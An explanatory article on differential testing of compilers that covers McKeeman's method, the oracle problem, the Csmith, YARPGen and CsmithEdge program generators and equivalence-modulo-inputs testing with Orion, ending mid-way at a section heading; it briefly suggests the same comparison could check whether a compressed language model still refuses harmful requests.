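# Differential testing of compilers, and whether the same comparison can detect safety regressions in language models

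## What is differential testing, and why do compilers need it?

Differential testing finds faults in software by giving the same input to several systems that should agree and comparing their results. A disagreement is evidence that at least one of the systems is faulty. The method suits software whose correct output nobody has worked out in advance, and compilers are the classic case. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of such testing, during which the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. People who deploy language models can make a similar comparison, for example by checking whether a compressed copy of a model still refuses the harmful requests that the original refused.

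### Compilers, crashes and miscompilations

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions that a processor can run. Most compilers also optimize the program, rewriting it to run faster or take up less space. The programmer controls how much the compiler does this by setting an optimization level. In GCC, a widely used free compiler for C and other languages, the levels run from -O0 (none) to -O3 (most), and a separate setting, -Os, aims for small size. According to GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, a compiler that does not optimize keeps every statement independent, so a programmer can stop the program between two statements, change a variable and get exactly the result they would expect from the source code. GCC's *Optimization Levels* explains that higher levels apply more global transformations and more computationally intensive analysis, and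 the exact set varies between releases.

At every optimization level, the rewritten program must compute the same thing as the original. For example, in the condition "x equals 0, or x is less than 5", the first half is redundant because 0 is already less than 5, so a compiler can delete it. The deletion is safe only when the first constant is smaller than the second, so the compiler must check this first. Yang and colleagues found a version of LLVM, another major open-source compiler, in which that check treated the constants as unsigned numbers. In 32 bits, −3 read as an unsigned number is 4,294,967,293, so the check found 0 to be smaller than −3, and LLVM shortened "x equals 0, or x is less than −3" to "x is less than −3". When x is 0, the original condition is true but the shortened one is false.

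A miscompilation, or wrong-code bug, occurs when the compiler finishes normally but produces a program with the wrong behavior. Besides wrong results, Yang and colleagues count compiled programs that crash when they should not, stop when they should run forever, or run forever when they should stop. In a compiler crash, the compiler itself exits with an error or fails to produce an executable, so the programmer finds out immediately. After a miscompilation, the programmer has a program that looks finished, and if it misbehaves, they are likely to suspect their own code. Li, Liu and Yu (2025) note that this misdirects debugging in *Solsmith*, a study of compilers for the smart-contract language Solidity.

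Programmers who suspect the compiler usually turn the optimizer off, which often works, but not always. Of the bugs that Yang and colleagues found, 4 in GCC and 19 in LLVM showed up even with optimization off (-O0), and 11 of those 23 were wrong-code bugs.

### The oracle problem

Compiler crashes are easy to judge because, as McKeeman wrote in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), the paper that named the method, "A crash is never the right answer." Miscompilations are harder to judge because the tester has to know what the compiled program should have printed.

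Software testers call whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong a test oracle. The term goes back to William Howden's work in 1978, according to Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the field. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. For an arbitrary C program, nobody has written down the right output, and the obvious ways of getting it all have drawbacks:

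- A person can work it out by hand. For a program that a machine has generated at random, McKeeman pointed out, this means following the same tedious steps that the computer will carry out. His generated programs ran to 500 or 600 lines.
- A tester can record the output once and check that later compilers reproduce it. This shows that nothing has changed, which is useful only if the recorded output was right.
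- A tester can write programs that check themselves. Christian Lindig's generator Quest, for instance, loads constants into complicated data structures, passes them to a function, and has the function check that the same constants arrive. Quest found 13 bugs this way. But the programs have to be simple enough for their answers to be known beforehand, and Yang and colleagues judged Quest far less expressive than their own generator, Csmith, which makes no attempt to predict what its programs will print.

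Barr and colleagues observe that a human serves as the oracle when nothing else is available. This rules out testing with a million programs.

### McKeeman's method

William McKeeman, who developed compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, had a method in which the tester feeds one program to several compilers, runs what each produces, and looks for a result that differs from the others. As Lipton (2019) explains in *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs*, if a legal program gives different outputs when compiled with two compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing what the program should print.

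Very few tests produce a difference when the software is good enough to use. McKeeman made up for this with volume, using machine time in place of human effort. A computer can generate and run millions of tests, so even a tiny proportion of disagreements yields a steady supply of bugs. He compared this to particle physics, where researchers also use machine time to examine millions of boring events and find a few interesting ones.

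His system automatically sorted the tests by whether the compiler under test crashed, that compiler looped forever, some of the compiled programs ended abnormally, or all of them finished with different outputs. If a comparison compiler crashed or looped, the system discarded the test, because the aim was not to find bugs in other people's compilers. Even so, most of the bugs it exposed were in the comparison compilers. Some of the test cases were tiny. One compiler treated the constant 1.1 as false in a condition, although any nonzero number counts as true in C. Another gave the wrong answer for `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`, which means "x divided by x, or 1 if x is 0" and so equals 1 for every integer.

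Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An oracle that compares compilers' outputs is not guaranteed to be either. Two compilers may print the same wrong number, for instance because they share code, and then the tester misses the bug. Two correct compilers may also print different numbers if the test program has more than one permissible result, and then the tester gets a false alarm.

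Yang and colleagues state that, to avoid false alarms, the systems must be deterministic implementations of the same specification and the input must be valid.

A deterministic program gives the same output every time it runs on the same input. A program that prints the time of day is not deterministic, even with a single compiler.

Differential testing requires compilers that implement the same specification, but the C standard leaves some choices to whoever writes the compiler. The type `int`, C's ordinary whole number, has 16 bits on some small embedded processors and 32 on desktop machines, so a calculation that fits in 32 bits may not fit in 16. Yang and colleagues therefore compared compilers only within groups of targets that make the same choices.

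C causes the most trouble with validity because its programs can have undefined behavior. A program has undefined behavior when it performs an operation, such as signed integer overflow, for which the C standard "imposes no requirements" (quoted in Svoboda, *Educational Undefined Behavior White Paper*). Such a program has no correct output, so a disagreement between two compilers about it is not evidence of a bug in either one.

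### Three comparisons and a vote

The systems under comparison need not come from different makers. *Compiler Testing* (2018), a review of the research literature, distinguishes three strategies.

A **cross-compiler comparison** builds one program with different compilers, such as GCC and LLVM, and compares the results. This was McKeeman's arrangement.

A **cross-level comparison**, also called a cross-optimization strategy, compiles the program with one compiler at different optimization levels. It needs no second compiler, which matters for languages that have only one. Testers often compare just the two extremes. *Configuring Test Generators using Bug Reports* (2020) compiled each program with GCC only at -O0 and -O3, because -O3 turns on almost every optimization that GCC has. The paper acknowledges that when two optimizations compete, -O3 may select one and so never run another that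 -O1 or -O2 would have run.

A **cross-version comparison** compiles the same program with different versions of one compiler. The versions can differ in their output or in whether they accept the program. *Finding Compiler Bugs through Cross-Language Code Generator and Differential Testing* (2025) describes a program that an earlier version of the Kotlin compiler rejected and the latest version accepted. The program was legal under Kotlin's rules, so the earlier version was wrong.

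McKeeman saw another use for comparing an old compiler with a new one. A company that replaces its compiler wants existing customers' programs to keep behaving as they did, and the comparison will flag every result that has changed, correct or not. The old compiler is the standard even where it was wrong, because the purpose is to detect changes rather than to find out which compiler is right.

Researchers are still developing variations of differential testing. *CLIR* (2026) presents a tester that looks for differences between the code the Cranelift compiler generates for one processor architecture and for another. Since architectures differ in what they support, its designers use separate test profiles for them.

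When only two results are compared, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not where. With three or more, the tester can take a vote. Yang and colleagues ran each program through several compilers and suspected whichever one was in the minority. They rightly call this a heuristic, since the majority can be wrong. McKeeman proposed measuring quality by running a million tests on a set of competing compilers and counting how often each one fails to match the majority. Developers of a compiler that does badly can fix it or prove the majority wrong, and in his view quality improves either way.

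### One function, worked through

Yang and colleagues open their paper with a bug in the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu 8.04, a Linux distribution from 2008. This is the whole of the code:

```c
int foo (void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

The function checks whether 1 is greater than 255 and returns 1 for true or 0 for false, so it should return 0. The only complication is that one variable is a signed `char` and the other is an unsigned `char`. Both types store a number in eight bits here, but the signed type runs from −128 to 127 and the unsigned type from 0 to 255, so neither can hold all the values of the other.

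C converts both numbers before comparing them. According to SEI's *INT02-C. Understand integer conversion rules*, a value of a type smaller than `int` becomes an `int` if `int` can represent every value of the original type. A 32-bit `int` can hold everything from −128 to 255, so x becomes the `int` 1 and y becomes the `int` 255, with neither value changing. Since 1 > 255 is false, the function must return 0. The function has no undefined behavior, and no choice that C leaves to compiler writers could change the result.

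Ubuntu's GCC returned 1, probably because it treated y as a signed number. The eight bits that store 255, 11111111, mean −1 when read as signed, so the compiler would have compared 1 with −1 and found 1 to be greater. This is an inference from the symptoms, but another user's bug report on Launchpad, *incorrect signed/unsigned conversions for short and char*, supports it. On the same Ubuntu compiler, 0 compared as greater than the unsigned `char` 128, which would happen if the compiler read 128 as −128. The 16-bit type `short` had the same problem.

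John Regehr, who co-wrote the paper, had already reported the problem to Ubuntu. His report, *gcc-4.2.3 on Hardy/ia32 miscompiles simple code*, lists what other compilers did with essentially the same function. Together with the paper's account, this list shows whether each comparison would have detected the problem.

| Comparison | What the tester compares | Results | Disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
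| Cross-level | Ubuntu's GCC 4.2.3 at every optimization level | 1 at all of them | No |
| Cross-version | Ubuntu's GCC 4.2.3 against GCC 4.1 and GCC 3.4 | 1 against 0 and 0 | Yes |
| Cross-compiler | Ubuntu's GCC 4.2.3 against the other compilers Regehr tried | 1 against 0 | Yes |

Comparing -O0 with -O3 on Ubuntu's compiler would not have revealed the bug, because both gave the same wrong answer. The levels in between gave it too, so adding them would not have helped. Switching off the optimizer would not have avoided the bug either. Only a different compiler, or a different version of this one, gave the correct answer, 0.

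Regehr's most informative comparison was with the official GCC 4.2.3, the same release without Ubuntu's changes. It returned 0, which suggested that those changes caused the wrong result. An Ubuntu developer confirmed the miscompilation and, in *Bugs introduced in GCC?* (Watson, 2008), put the patches at about 40 KB, excluding packaging files and routine updates from the GCC project. The corrected compiler reached Ubuntu 8.04 users on October 22, 2008.

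## How does a random generator produce programs whose output can be compared?

Many programs that compile without complaint are useless for comparing compilers. In *CSMITHEDGE*, Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson describe a C function that prints "Overflow!" if `x*x` is less than 0. When x is 1,000,000, the square is too big for a 32-bit `int`. If GCC 7.5 or LLVM 11 compiles the function without optimization, the program prints the message, because the processor's arithmetic wraps around to −727,379,968. At -O2 the program prints nothing, because signed overflow is undefined behavior and the optimizer may assume that it never happens. Without overflow a square cannot be negative, so the optimizer deletes the test. The C standard permits both results, so the difference is not evidence of a compiler bug.

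C99, the 1999 version of that standard, has 191 kinds of undefined behavior. It also has 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, where the compiler has several options and need not take the same one each time. One example is the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. A generated program is suitable for differential testing only if it never executes undefined behavior and its output does not depend on any unspecified choice.

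Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, list the ways a generator can achieve this:

- It can leave out every construct that might go wrong. Lindig's Quest did so by generating no arithmetic, which is safe but tests little of the optimizer.
- It can generate programs freely and discard the bad ones. This works for small programs but not for large ones. If each of 1,000 operations independently had a 1% chance of being undefined, only about one program in 23,000 would be usable.
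- It can add checks to the generated program, which step in at run time before an undefined operation happens.
- It can analyze the program while writing it, and never write the undefined operation.

Csmith, the generator that Yang and colleagues built, combines run-time checks with analysis during generation.

### How Csmith builds a program

Csmith is a C++ program of about 40,000 lines, developed from an existing generator called Randprog that had about 1,600 lines. The programs it generates contain functions, global and local variables, `if` statements, loops, jumps, arrays, pointers and structs (which group several values into one). The 2011 version did not generate strings, floating-point numbers, dynamic memory, unions, recursion or function pointers. *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers* (Yang, 2014) describes a later version that also generates unions.

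Csmith first creates a random collection of struct types. It then starts writing a single function and works from the top down, so that the function receives a block of code, the block receives statements, and the statements receive expressions. A grammar lists the productions, meaning the forms that each part may take. A statement, for example, may be an assignment, an `if`, a `for` loop or a `return`. At every point in the program Csmith goes through the same steps:

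1. **Choose a production.** A table gives each option a probability, and Csmith draws one at random. A filter then accepts or rejects the choice. It rejects a `continue` outside a loop, for instance, or a statement nested more deeply than the user's limit. After a rejection Csmith draws again.
2. **Choose a target.** If the production needs a variable or a function, Csmith picks an existing one at random or creates a new one.
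3. **Choose a type**, if the production leaves one open.
4. **Fill in the parts.** An `if` statement has a condition and one or two branches, and Csmith runs the same procedure for each.
5. **Update the pointer records**, which list what every pointer may now refer to.
6. **Check that the new fragment is safe.** If it is, Csmith commits it to the program. If not, Csmith drops the fragment and rolls its records back to their earlier state.

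Because of step 2, Csmith creates functions and variables only when something refers to them. When it writes a call to a function that does not exist yet, it suspends the current function, writes all of the new one, and then returns to the suspended one. It finishes when it has completed the function it started with. According to Yang, it adds at most ten other functions by default.

Yang and colleagues tuned the 80 probabilities by hand until the programs had a balanced mix of arithmetic, loops, pointers and other features. They wanted to test the compiler's middle end, the stage where the compiler transforms the program after reading it and before producing machine instructions. Csmith therefore never adds redundant parentheses to an expression. Compilers remove them early, so they would make the programs look more varied without testing the middle end any further.

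### Tracking pointers and side effects

The safety check in step 6 relies on two analyses that run while Csmith writes the program.

Points-to analysis keeps a set of possible targets for each pointer. The set can include the null pointer, which refers to nothing, and an invalid pointer, which refers to a local variable that no longer exists. A program can test for null before using a pointer, but C has no portable way to test at run time whether a local variable still exists. Csmith therefore rejects any code that would use a pointer after its variable has gone. It still lets pointers outlive local variables by escaping into global variables, because Yang and colleagues considered a ban on this too restrictive.

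Effect analysis records which locations each expression, statement and function may read and which it may write. Suppose Csmith is generating `p + func()`, and `func` may modify `p`. The sum then depends on whether the program reads `p` before or after the call, and C does not specify the order. Csmith discards the call and generates something else. It cannot get stuck, because each attempt has some chance of producing a constant, which conflicts with nothing.

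Loops are harder because code that was safe when Csmith wrote it can become unsafe later. Yang and colleagues give this example:

```c
int i;
int *p = &i;
while (...) {
  *p = 3;
  ...
  p = 0;
}
```

When Csmith generates `*p = 3`, the pointer `p` refers to `i`, so the assignment is safe. The last line of the loop then sets `p` to null. On the second iteration, `*p = 3` writes through a null pointer, which is undefined behavior.

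Csmith catches this problem when it closes the loop, by running a full analysis that follows the path from the end of the loop back to the start. Until then, it checks only that each new statement is safe at the point where it appears. If the full analysis finds an unsafe statement, Csmith deletes code from the end of the loop until the program is safe again. Here, deleting `p = 0` is enough. This is about three times faster than running the full analysis after every new statement.

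### Which hazards Csmith avoids during generation, and which at run time

Analysis during generation cannot rule out every hazard, because some depend on the values the program computes. For these, Csmith adds checks to the generated program. The table gives the list from Yang and colleagues.

| Hazard | During generation | At run time |
|---|---|---|
| Using a variable before it has a value | Give every variable an initial value; forbid jumps over that step | None |
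| Losing a `const` or `volatile` label when copying a pointer | Static analysis | None |
| Infinite recursion | Never generate recursion | None |
| Signed integer overflow | Bound the loop variables | Safe-arithmetic wrappers |
| Reading or writing outside an array | Bound the loop variables | Force the index into range |
| Dependence on the order of a function's arguments | Effect analysis | None |
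| Conflicting reads and writes within one expression | Effect analysis | None |
| Using a local variable that no longer exists | Points-to analysis | None |
| Using a null pointer | Points-to analysis | Null-pointer checks |

A safe-arithmetic wrapper is a small function or macro that takes the place of an operator such as `+` or `/`. Yang prints the one for division:

```c
int32_t safe_div(int32_t si1, int32_t si2)
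{
  if ((si2 == 0) ||
      ((si1 == INT_MIN) && (si2 == (-1)))) {
    return si1;
  } else {
    return (si1 / si2);
  }
}
```

Division by zero is undefined. So is dividing `INT_MIN` (−2,147,483,648) by −1, because the answer is one more than the largest 32-bit signed integer. In both cases the wrapper returns the first number unchanged. The result only has to be the same under every correct compiler, so it doesn't matter that it isn't the right answer to the division.

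Wrappers like this are easy to get wrong. Yang and colleagues looked at several existing safe arithmetic libraries and found that some executed undefined operations while checking for them.

### The checksum

Csmith ends each program with a `main` function that calls the first function Csmith generated, combines the final values of the global variables into a checksum, and prints it. A checksum is a single number computed from many values, so a change in any of them will almost certainly change it. The tester then compares one number per compiled program. The checksum leaves out pointers because two correct compilers can place the same variable at different addresses, and comparing those addresses would produce false alarms.

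The comparison covers only the program's final state, so it misses a miscompilation if the program overwrites the wrong value before it finishes. Yang considered printing checksums along the way but decided against it because the extra checks might change how the compiler treats the program and so hide some bugs, and because two correct runs could perform their effects in different orders. He expected that with enough random programs, a bug hidden in one would eventually show up in another.

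About 10% of Csmith's programs apparently never finish, and the tester discards them after a time limit. Yang and colleagues could have generated only programs that are sure to stop, but this would have forced loops into rigid patterns and prevented Csmith from finding compiler bugs that make an endless program stop. Csmith did find some of these bugs.

### What Csmith found

Yang and colleagues reported bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, five of them commercial. In each commercial compiler, Csmith found both crashes and miscompilations within a few hours of testing. It also found miscompilations in unproved parts of CompCert, a compiler whose optimizations have been mathematically proved correct.

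Most of the more than 325 bugs were in GCC and LLVM, whose developers responded best to reports. GCC had 79 bugs, including 29 wrong-code bugs, and LLVM had 202, including 66 wrong-code bugs. GCC's developers gave 25 of their 79 the highest priority, meaning they would not release a new version until those bugs were fixed. The team estimated the cost at less than $1,000 per bug, including salaries and machines. According to Yang, the total for GCC and LLVM alone had passed 450 by 2014, after four and a quarter years of testing.

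To measure how the two compilers had changed over time, the team also compiled one million Csmith programs with ten versions of LLVM (1.9 to 2.8) and eleven versions of GCC (3.0 to 4.5), each at five optimization levels. The runs took 20 machines about a week and a half. Crashes became at least a thousand times rarer in both compilers between the earliest and latest versions, falling from 4.556% to 0.0022% in LLVM. LLVM's wrong-code rate rose to 7.5% in one release before dropping to 0.0002% in version 2.8.

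These are rates of failing tests rather than counts of bugs, and one common bug can make thousands of tests fail. Yang and colleagues had no automatic way to tell which failures had the same cause. The developers were also fixing bugs found with Csmith, so the later versions probably improved more on Csmith's programs than on other code.

Large programs are better at finding bugs than small ones. Yang and colleagues ran Csmith for 24 hours at each of a range of program sizes and counted the distinct crashes. Programs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (the words and symbols of the source code), averaging 81 KB, caused the most. The researchers suggest that more features can interact in a large program, and that the compiler spends less of its time starting up. Programs larger than this caused fewer crashes, probably because the running time of some algorithms in Csmith and the compilers grows faster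 than the program does. But no developer will read an 81 KB random program, so the tester has to shrink it before reporting the bug.

In a one-week comparison, Csmith found 86 different crashes. An improved version of Randprog found 33, Quest 20, the original Randprog 14 and McKeeman's generator 9. McKeeman's generator could produce every legal C program, so being able to produce a wide range of programs is not enough to find many bugs.

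Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to the compilers' standard test suites barely raised code coverage, the share of a compiler's own source code that runs during testing. Line coverage rose from 75.13% to 75.58% for GCC and from 74.54% to 74.69% for Clang, LLVM's C compiler. Yang and colleagues count this as a negative result. Their best guess is that the measure is too shallow, because a line counts as covered once it has run with any values. For example, the line of LLVM that mishandles "x equals 0, or x is less than −3" gives the right answer for most pairs of constants, so an ordinary test can cover it without revealing the bug.

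### The price of caution

A generator eventually stops finding bugs. In July 2019 Regehr wrote on Twitter that he had run a million Csmith tests on LLVM overnight without a single crash or miscompilation. Livinskii and colleagues point out that other methods kept finding many bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had stopped. Their explanation is that every generator has biases that keep it from testing certain parts of the compiler.

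In Csmith's case, one such bias comes from the wrappers. Much of an optimizer consists of rules that replace a short pattern of operations with a more efficient one. One GCC rule turns `x * C == y * C` into `x == y`, where C is a nonzero constant and overflow is undefined. Csmith never writes `x * C` on its own. It writes a wrapper that returns the product if it fits and `x` if it does not, so the code contains a choice between two values instead of the plain multiplication in the rule's pattern. According to Even-Mendoza and colleagues, this may prevent such rules from applying at all, which would hide any bugs in them.

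### YARPGen: changing the operation instead of guarding it

YARPGen, by Livinskii and colleagues, generates C and C++ programs without run-time checks. Its main test functions contain no loops, so each statement runs at most once and YARPGen can compute the exact value of every variable as it writes the program. It works through each expression from the innermost operation outwards. When an operation would be undefined for the values it will actually receive, YARPGen swaps it for a similar one that is safe:

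| Operation | Undefined when | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| `-a` | a is the smallest possible value | `+a` |
| `a + b` | the sum is out of range | `a - b` |
| `a * b` | the product is out of range | `a / b`, or `a - b` if a is the smallest value and b is −1 |
| `a / b` | b is 0 | `a * b` |

The team tested every rewrite exhaustively on 4-bit numbers and used an automatic theorem prover to prove some of them correct for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The compiler receives a program that contains ordinary arithmetic without wrappers.

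A compiler might compute every value in a test, as YARPGen can, and reduce the whole test to a constant. YARPGen prevents this by putting the starting values in one file and the test functions in another. A compiler that handles one file at a time does not have the values when it optimizes the functions.

YARPGen also has enough information to predict the right output and write programs that check themselves. Livinskii and colleagues chose differential testing instead because automatic tools shrink a failing program by cutting pieces out of it, and most cuts to a self-checking program would also change the expected answer.

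The other new idea in YARPGen is the generation policy, which skews the random choices so that particular optimizations have more chances to apply. Many optimizer rules need a dense cluster of one kind of operation, such as bitwise operations (which act on the individual bits of a number), and such clusters are rare when a generator picks operators evenly from the full list. YARPGen therefore restricts some regions of the code to one family of operators. It also favors small constants and constants near the limits of a type, and it reuses constants and subexpressions it has already generated. For every program, it draws 23 of its settings at random, so 85% of the variables might have type `char` in one program and only 3% in the next.

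The core of one GCC test case, which triggered bug 81503, shows what this produces:

```c
if (a + b * ~(0 != 5))
    c = -~(b * ~(0 != 5)) + 2147483647;
```

The variable `a` holds 41,461 and `b` holds 3,419. The expression `b * ~(0 != 5)` appears twice, and the constant at the end is the largest 32-bit signed integer. Since `0 != 5` is 1 and `~1` is −2, the repeated expression equals −6,838. Adding `a` makes the condition 34,623, which counts as true. The operators `-~` add 1 to the repeated expression, giving −6,837, and adding the constant gives 2,147,476,810, but the program GCC produced printed −2,147,483,648. Csmith would have guarded the arithmetic with wrappers.

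Over two years YARPGen found 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's C++ compiler, and developers fixed most of them. The wrong-code bugs numbered 51 in GCC, 46 in Intel's compiler and only 9 in LLVM. Like Csmith, YARPGen added little line coverage beyond the compilers' own tests, about 1 percentage point for GCC and 0.1 for LLVM.

The evidence that generation policies help find bugs is weaker than the evidence that YARPGen finds bugs. Livinskii and colleagues took nine LLVM crash bugs and ran YARPGen for 72 hours with the policies and 72 hours without them. Four of the bugs appeared only with the policies, but two of those appeared just once, which could be chance. Another bug appeared nearly five times as often without the policies. The team also counted how often each optimization ran. With the policies, these counts rose by an average of 40% for GCC and 20% for LLVM, although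 more LLVM counts fell (108) than rose (94). The team assumed, but did not test, that running an optimization more often exposes more of its bugs. Given these mixed results, they switch the policies off in some runs.

YARPGen also restricts its programs considerably to avoid the need for checks. They have no function calls or pointer arithmetic, and support for loops and floating-point numbers was experimental. Csmith supports some of these features, so the two tools complement each other.

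### CsmithEdge: removing the guards that are not needed

Even-Mendoza and colleagues tried to improve Csmith without writing a new generator. Their extension, CsmithEdge, starts from the fact that most wrappers have no effect when the program runs. A division needs its wrapper only if the program would otherwise divide by zero, or `INT_MIN` by −1.

To find out which wrappers are needed, CsmithEdge makes each one print a warning whenever it prevents an unsafe operation, then runs the program. One run is enough because a Csmith program takes no input and so does the same thing every time. CsmithEdge then removes every wrapper that printed nothing. For example, if a loop divides by a counter that goes from 8 down to −8, the division keeps its wrapper because the counter passes through 0. An addition in the same loop that never overflows becomes a plain `+`.

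CsmithEdge also relaxes some of Csmith's generation rules. With a certain probability, it leaves a variable uninitialized, writes an array index that may be out of range, or uses a pointer that may be null. Much of the code in a Csmith program never runs, so an out-of-range index there is harmless, but Csmith has to avoid it because it cannot determine during generation which code will run.

Some of the relaxed programs execute undefined behavior, so CsmithEdge checks them with existing detection tools such as AddressSanitizer, which finds invalid memory accesses. Running these slow tools on every program left 105 usable programs per hour, against 346 for ordinary Csmith on the same machine. The team then changed CsmithEdge to compare the compilers' results first and run the detection tools only when the results differ. This raised the figure to 215, which makes CsmithEdge about 1.6 times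 slower than Csmith.

Over six months, CsmithEdge found seven previously unknown miscompilations, five in GCC, one in LLVM and one in Microsoft's compiler. It also found two GCC hangs, which GCC's developers had already fixed independently. The team ran ordinary Csmith on recent versions of GCC and LLVM over the same period and found nothing.

Six of the seven miscompilations appeared only when CsmithEdge had removed the redundant wrappers and written the remaining ones as macros, which place the check directly in the expression. Csmith's default is to write them as functions, and a compiler may leave those as separate calls that the optimizer cannot see into. One GCC bug involved this line:

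```c
long x = ((long) (ONE || (y = 1L)) % 8L);
```

The constant `ONE` is 1. In C, the program must not evaluate the right side of `||` when the left side is true, so `y` should keep its value of 0. GCC produced a program that set `y` to 1.

The bug in Microsoft's compiler depended on one of the relaxed rules. The program contained an access far outside an array, `A[13218][231]`, in code that could never run. The compiler moved the access into code that did run, and the program crashed. Csmith could not have found this bug because it does not generate out-of-range indexes.

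Coverage improved only slightly. After 135,000 programs, CsmithEdge had covered about 4,400 more lines of GCC than Csmith had, and about 500 more of LLVM. Much of the gain in GCC came from rules for simplifying expressions, which the wrappers had made harder to reach.

### Generators that learn from existing code

Csmith and YARPGen both took years of work on the rules of C. A generator that learns the structure of a language from examples could avoid this effort, and Livinskii and colleagues discuss two early attempts. DeepFuzz (2019) generates C programs, 82% of which compile. It does not try to avoid undefined behavior because it is meant to find crashes rather than miscompilations. DeepSmith (2018) mainly tests compilers for OpenCL, a language for programming graphics chips and other processors. Its programs can contain undefined behavior or give different results from run to run, so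 separate tools filter out such programs before the comparison.

A machine-learning model can learn what C looks like more easily than it can learn which C programs have a single meaning. For example, whether an operation overflows depends on its input values, which may be computed hundreds of lines earlier. In 2020, Livinskii and colleagues considered it an open question whether machine learning could master such properties.

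Filtering avoids the problem if the filter is reliable and enough programs survive it. Yang had rejected this approach for Csmith, arguing that static analysis could not detect every kind of ambiguity and that each discarded program wasted computing time. CsmithEdge's results are more encouraging. Of the programs that differed from what Csmith would have written, 40% were free of undefined behavior. The team examined many apparent miscompilations by hand and found only one program in which the detectors had missed undefined behavior. But CsmithEdge relaxes Csmith's analysis only in places. A learned generator with no such analysis would probably lose a much larger share of its programs, especially the long ones, which were most productive in Csmith's tests.

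## How can one compiler be tested against itself with equivalent programs?

Testers who use Csmith and YARPGen compare at least two builds of each program. A tester can instead keep the compiler fixed and change the program. If two programs must give the same result and their compiled versions do not, the compiler has mistranslated at least one of them. *Soliduzz* (2026), which presents a tester for smart-contract compilers, gives the example of `2 * x` and `x + x`.

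The hard part is producing large programs that are certain to be equivalent. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) made this much easier by requiring the programs to agree only on inputs the tester has chosen.

### Equivalence on chosen inputs

Let P be a program and I a set of inputs that it accepts. A program Q is equivalent to P modulo I if

P(i) = Q(i) for every input i in I.

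A program Q is an equivalence modulo inputs (EMI) variant of a program P if, under the rules of the language, both should give the same result on every input in a set I. They may differ on other inputs. If the language is deterministic and the compiled P and Q give different results on some input in I, the compiler has a bug. The definition does not depend on C, and *QEMI* (2026) applies it to software for quantum computers.

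Here is a small example, in which `n` is the program's input:

```c
int x = 5;
if (n > 100)
  x = 7;
printf("%d", x);
```

Suppose the set I contains only the input 3. The assignment `x = 7` does not run on that input, so a tester can delete it and the program will still print 5. On the input 200, the original prints 7 and the variant prints 5, but the tester never runs either program on that input.

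The compiler does not receive I and must translate the variant correctly for all inputs, so it analyzes the code that does not run on I the same way as the rest. In the original, it must allow for `x` being 7. In the variant, `x` is always 5, so the compiler can replace it with a constant and perhaps simplify whatever uses it. Changing code that does not run on I can therefore change how the compiler optimizes code that does, while the output on I must stay the same.

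Csmith's programs take no input, so an EMI variant of one is equivalent to the original in the ordinary sense.

### Orion

Le and colleagues built a tool called Orion that makes variants by deletion. Given a compiler, a seed program and a set of inputs, it works as follows:

1. Compile the seed program at -O0 and run it on each input. Record the output and which lines ran.
2. Go through the program's statements. For each one that did not run, decide at random whether to delete it. Deleting a statement also deletes everything nested inside it. If the statement stays, go on to the statements inside it.
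3. Compile the resulting variant at -O0, -O1, -Os, -O2 and -O3, for both 32-bit and 64-bit processors.
4. Run each compiled variant on the same inputs and compare its output with the recorded output. Report any difference as a bug.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a new variant. Le and colleagues found that about eight variants per seed was a good balance between speed and bugs found.

Orion uses gcov, a tool that comes with GCC, to find which lines ran. Since gcov counts lines rather than statements, its records can mislead. In one program, gcov marked the first line of a `for` loop as not run, although a `break` inside the loop had run seven times. Only the part of the line that advances the loop had not run. Deleting the loop would have changed what the program does, so Orion deletes a statement only if nothing inside it ran either.

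Orion takes the expected output in step 1 from the compiler under test, so it has no independent source for the right answer. If the -O0 build is wrong and the optimized builds are right, Orion will report a real bug but attribute it to the wrong builds. If every build is wrong in the same way, Orion will report nothing. For example, Ubuntu's GCC evaluated 1 > 255 as true at every optimization level. Orion would have recorded that wrong answer as the expected one, and any variant that kept the comparison would have matched it.

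Orion also compares the variant at, say, -O3 with the seed at -O0, so a difference could come from the change in optimization level alone. Comparing the seed's own results at the two levels would then find the bug too. Le and colleagues report that none of their seed programs triggered a bug before Orion changed them.

### Why valid seeds give valid variants

Much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code exists to avoid undefined behavior. Orion, at about 1,500 lines, needs none of this because it deletes only code that the inputs in I never reach. On those inputs, a variant performs exactly the same operations as its seed. An undefined operation matters only if the program performs it, so if the seed has no undefined behavior on I, neither does the variant.

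Deleting statements at random would not give the same guarantee, because it might remove the line that gives a variable its first value, and the program would then read an uninitialized variable. The guarantee also covers only the inputs in I and requires a valid seed, so Orion still relies on Csmith, or on a programmer, for good seeds.

### LLVM bug 14972: a function becomes small enough to inline

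One of Orion's seeds was a short program from GCC's own test suite. Its function `f` receives three small structs and a number, compares each value with the expected one, and calls `abort` to stop the program if any is wrong. All the values are right, so none of the ten calls to `abort` runs. Orion deleted five of them, and Clang miscompiled the resulting program for 32-bit processors at -Os and above.

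Le and colleagues sent LLVM's developers a smaller version with a single struct of three one-byte fields. The program sets all three fields to 1 and passes the struct to a function, which calls `abort` if the first or the last field is not 1. The program therefore ends normally if it is compiled correctly.

A compiler can inline a function, which means replacing a call to it with a copy of its body. Clang does this only when the function is small enough. The original `f` was too large to inline, but the shortened version was not.

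After inlining, two optimizations conflicted. The developers believed that one of them combined the steps that fill in the struct into a single 32-bit read, which went one byte past the end of the three-byte struct. The other optimization treated that read as undefined behavior and left out instructions that the program needed to set up the struct. The C program never reads past the struct, so the compiler itself introduced the undefined behavior.

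Le and colleagues confirmed the explanation by adding the keyword `inline` to `f` in the original program, which then failed too. Without the keyword, `f` had exceeded Clang's size limit for inlining, so the bug had not appeared.

### GCC bug 58731: an overflow in code that never runs

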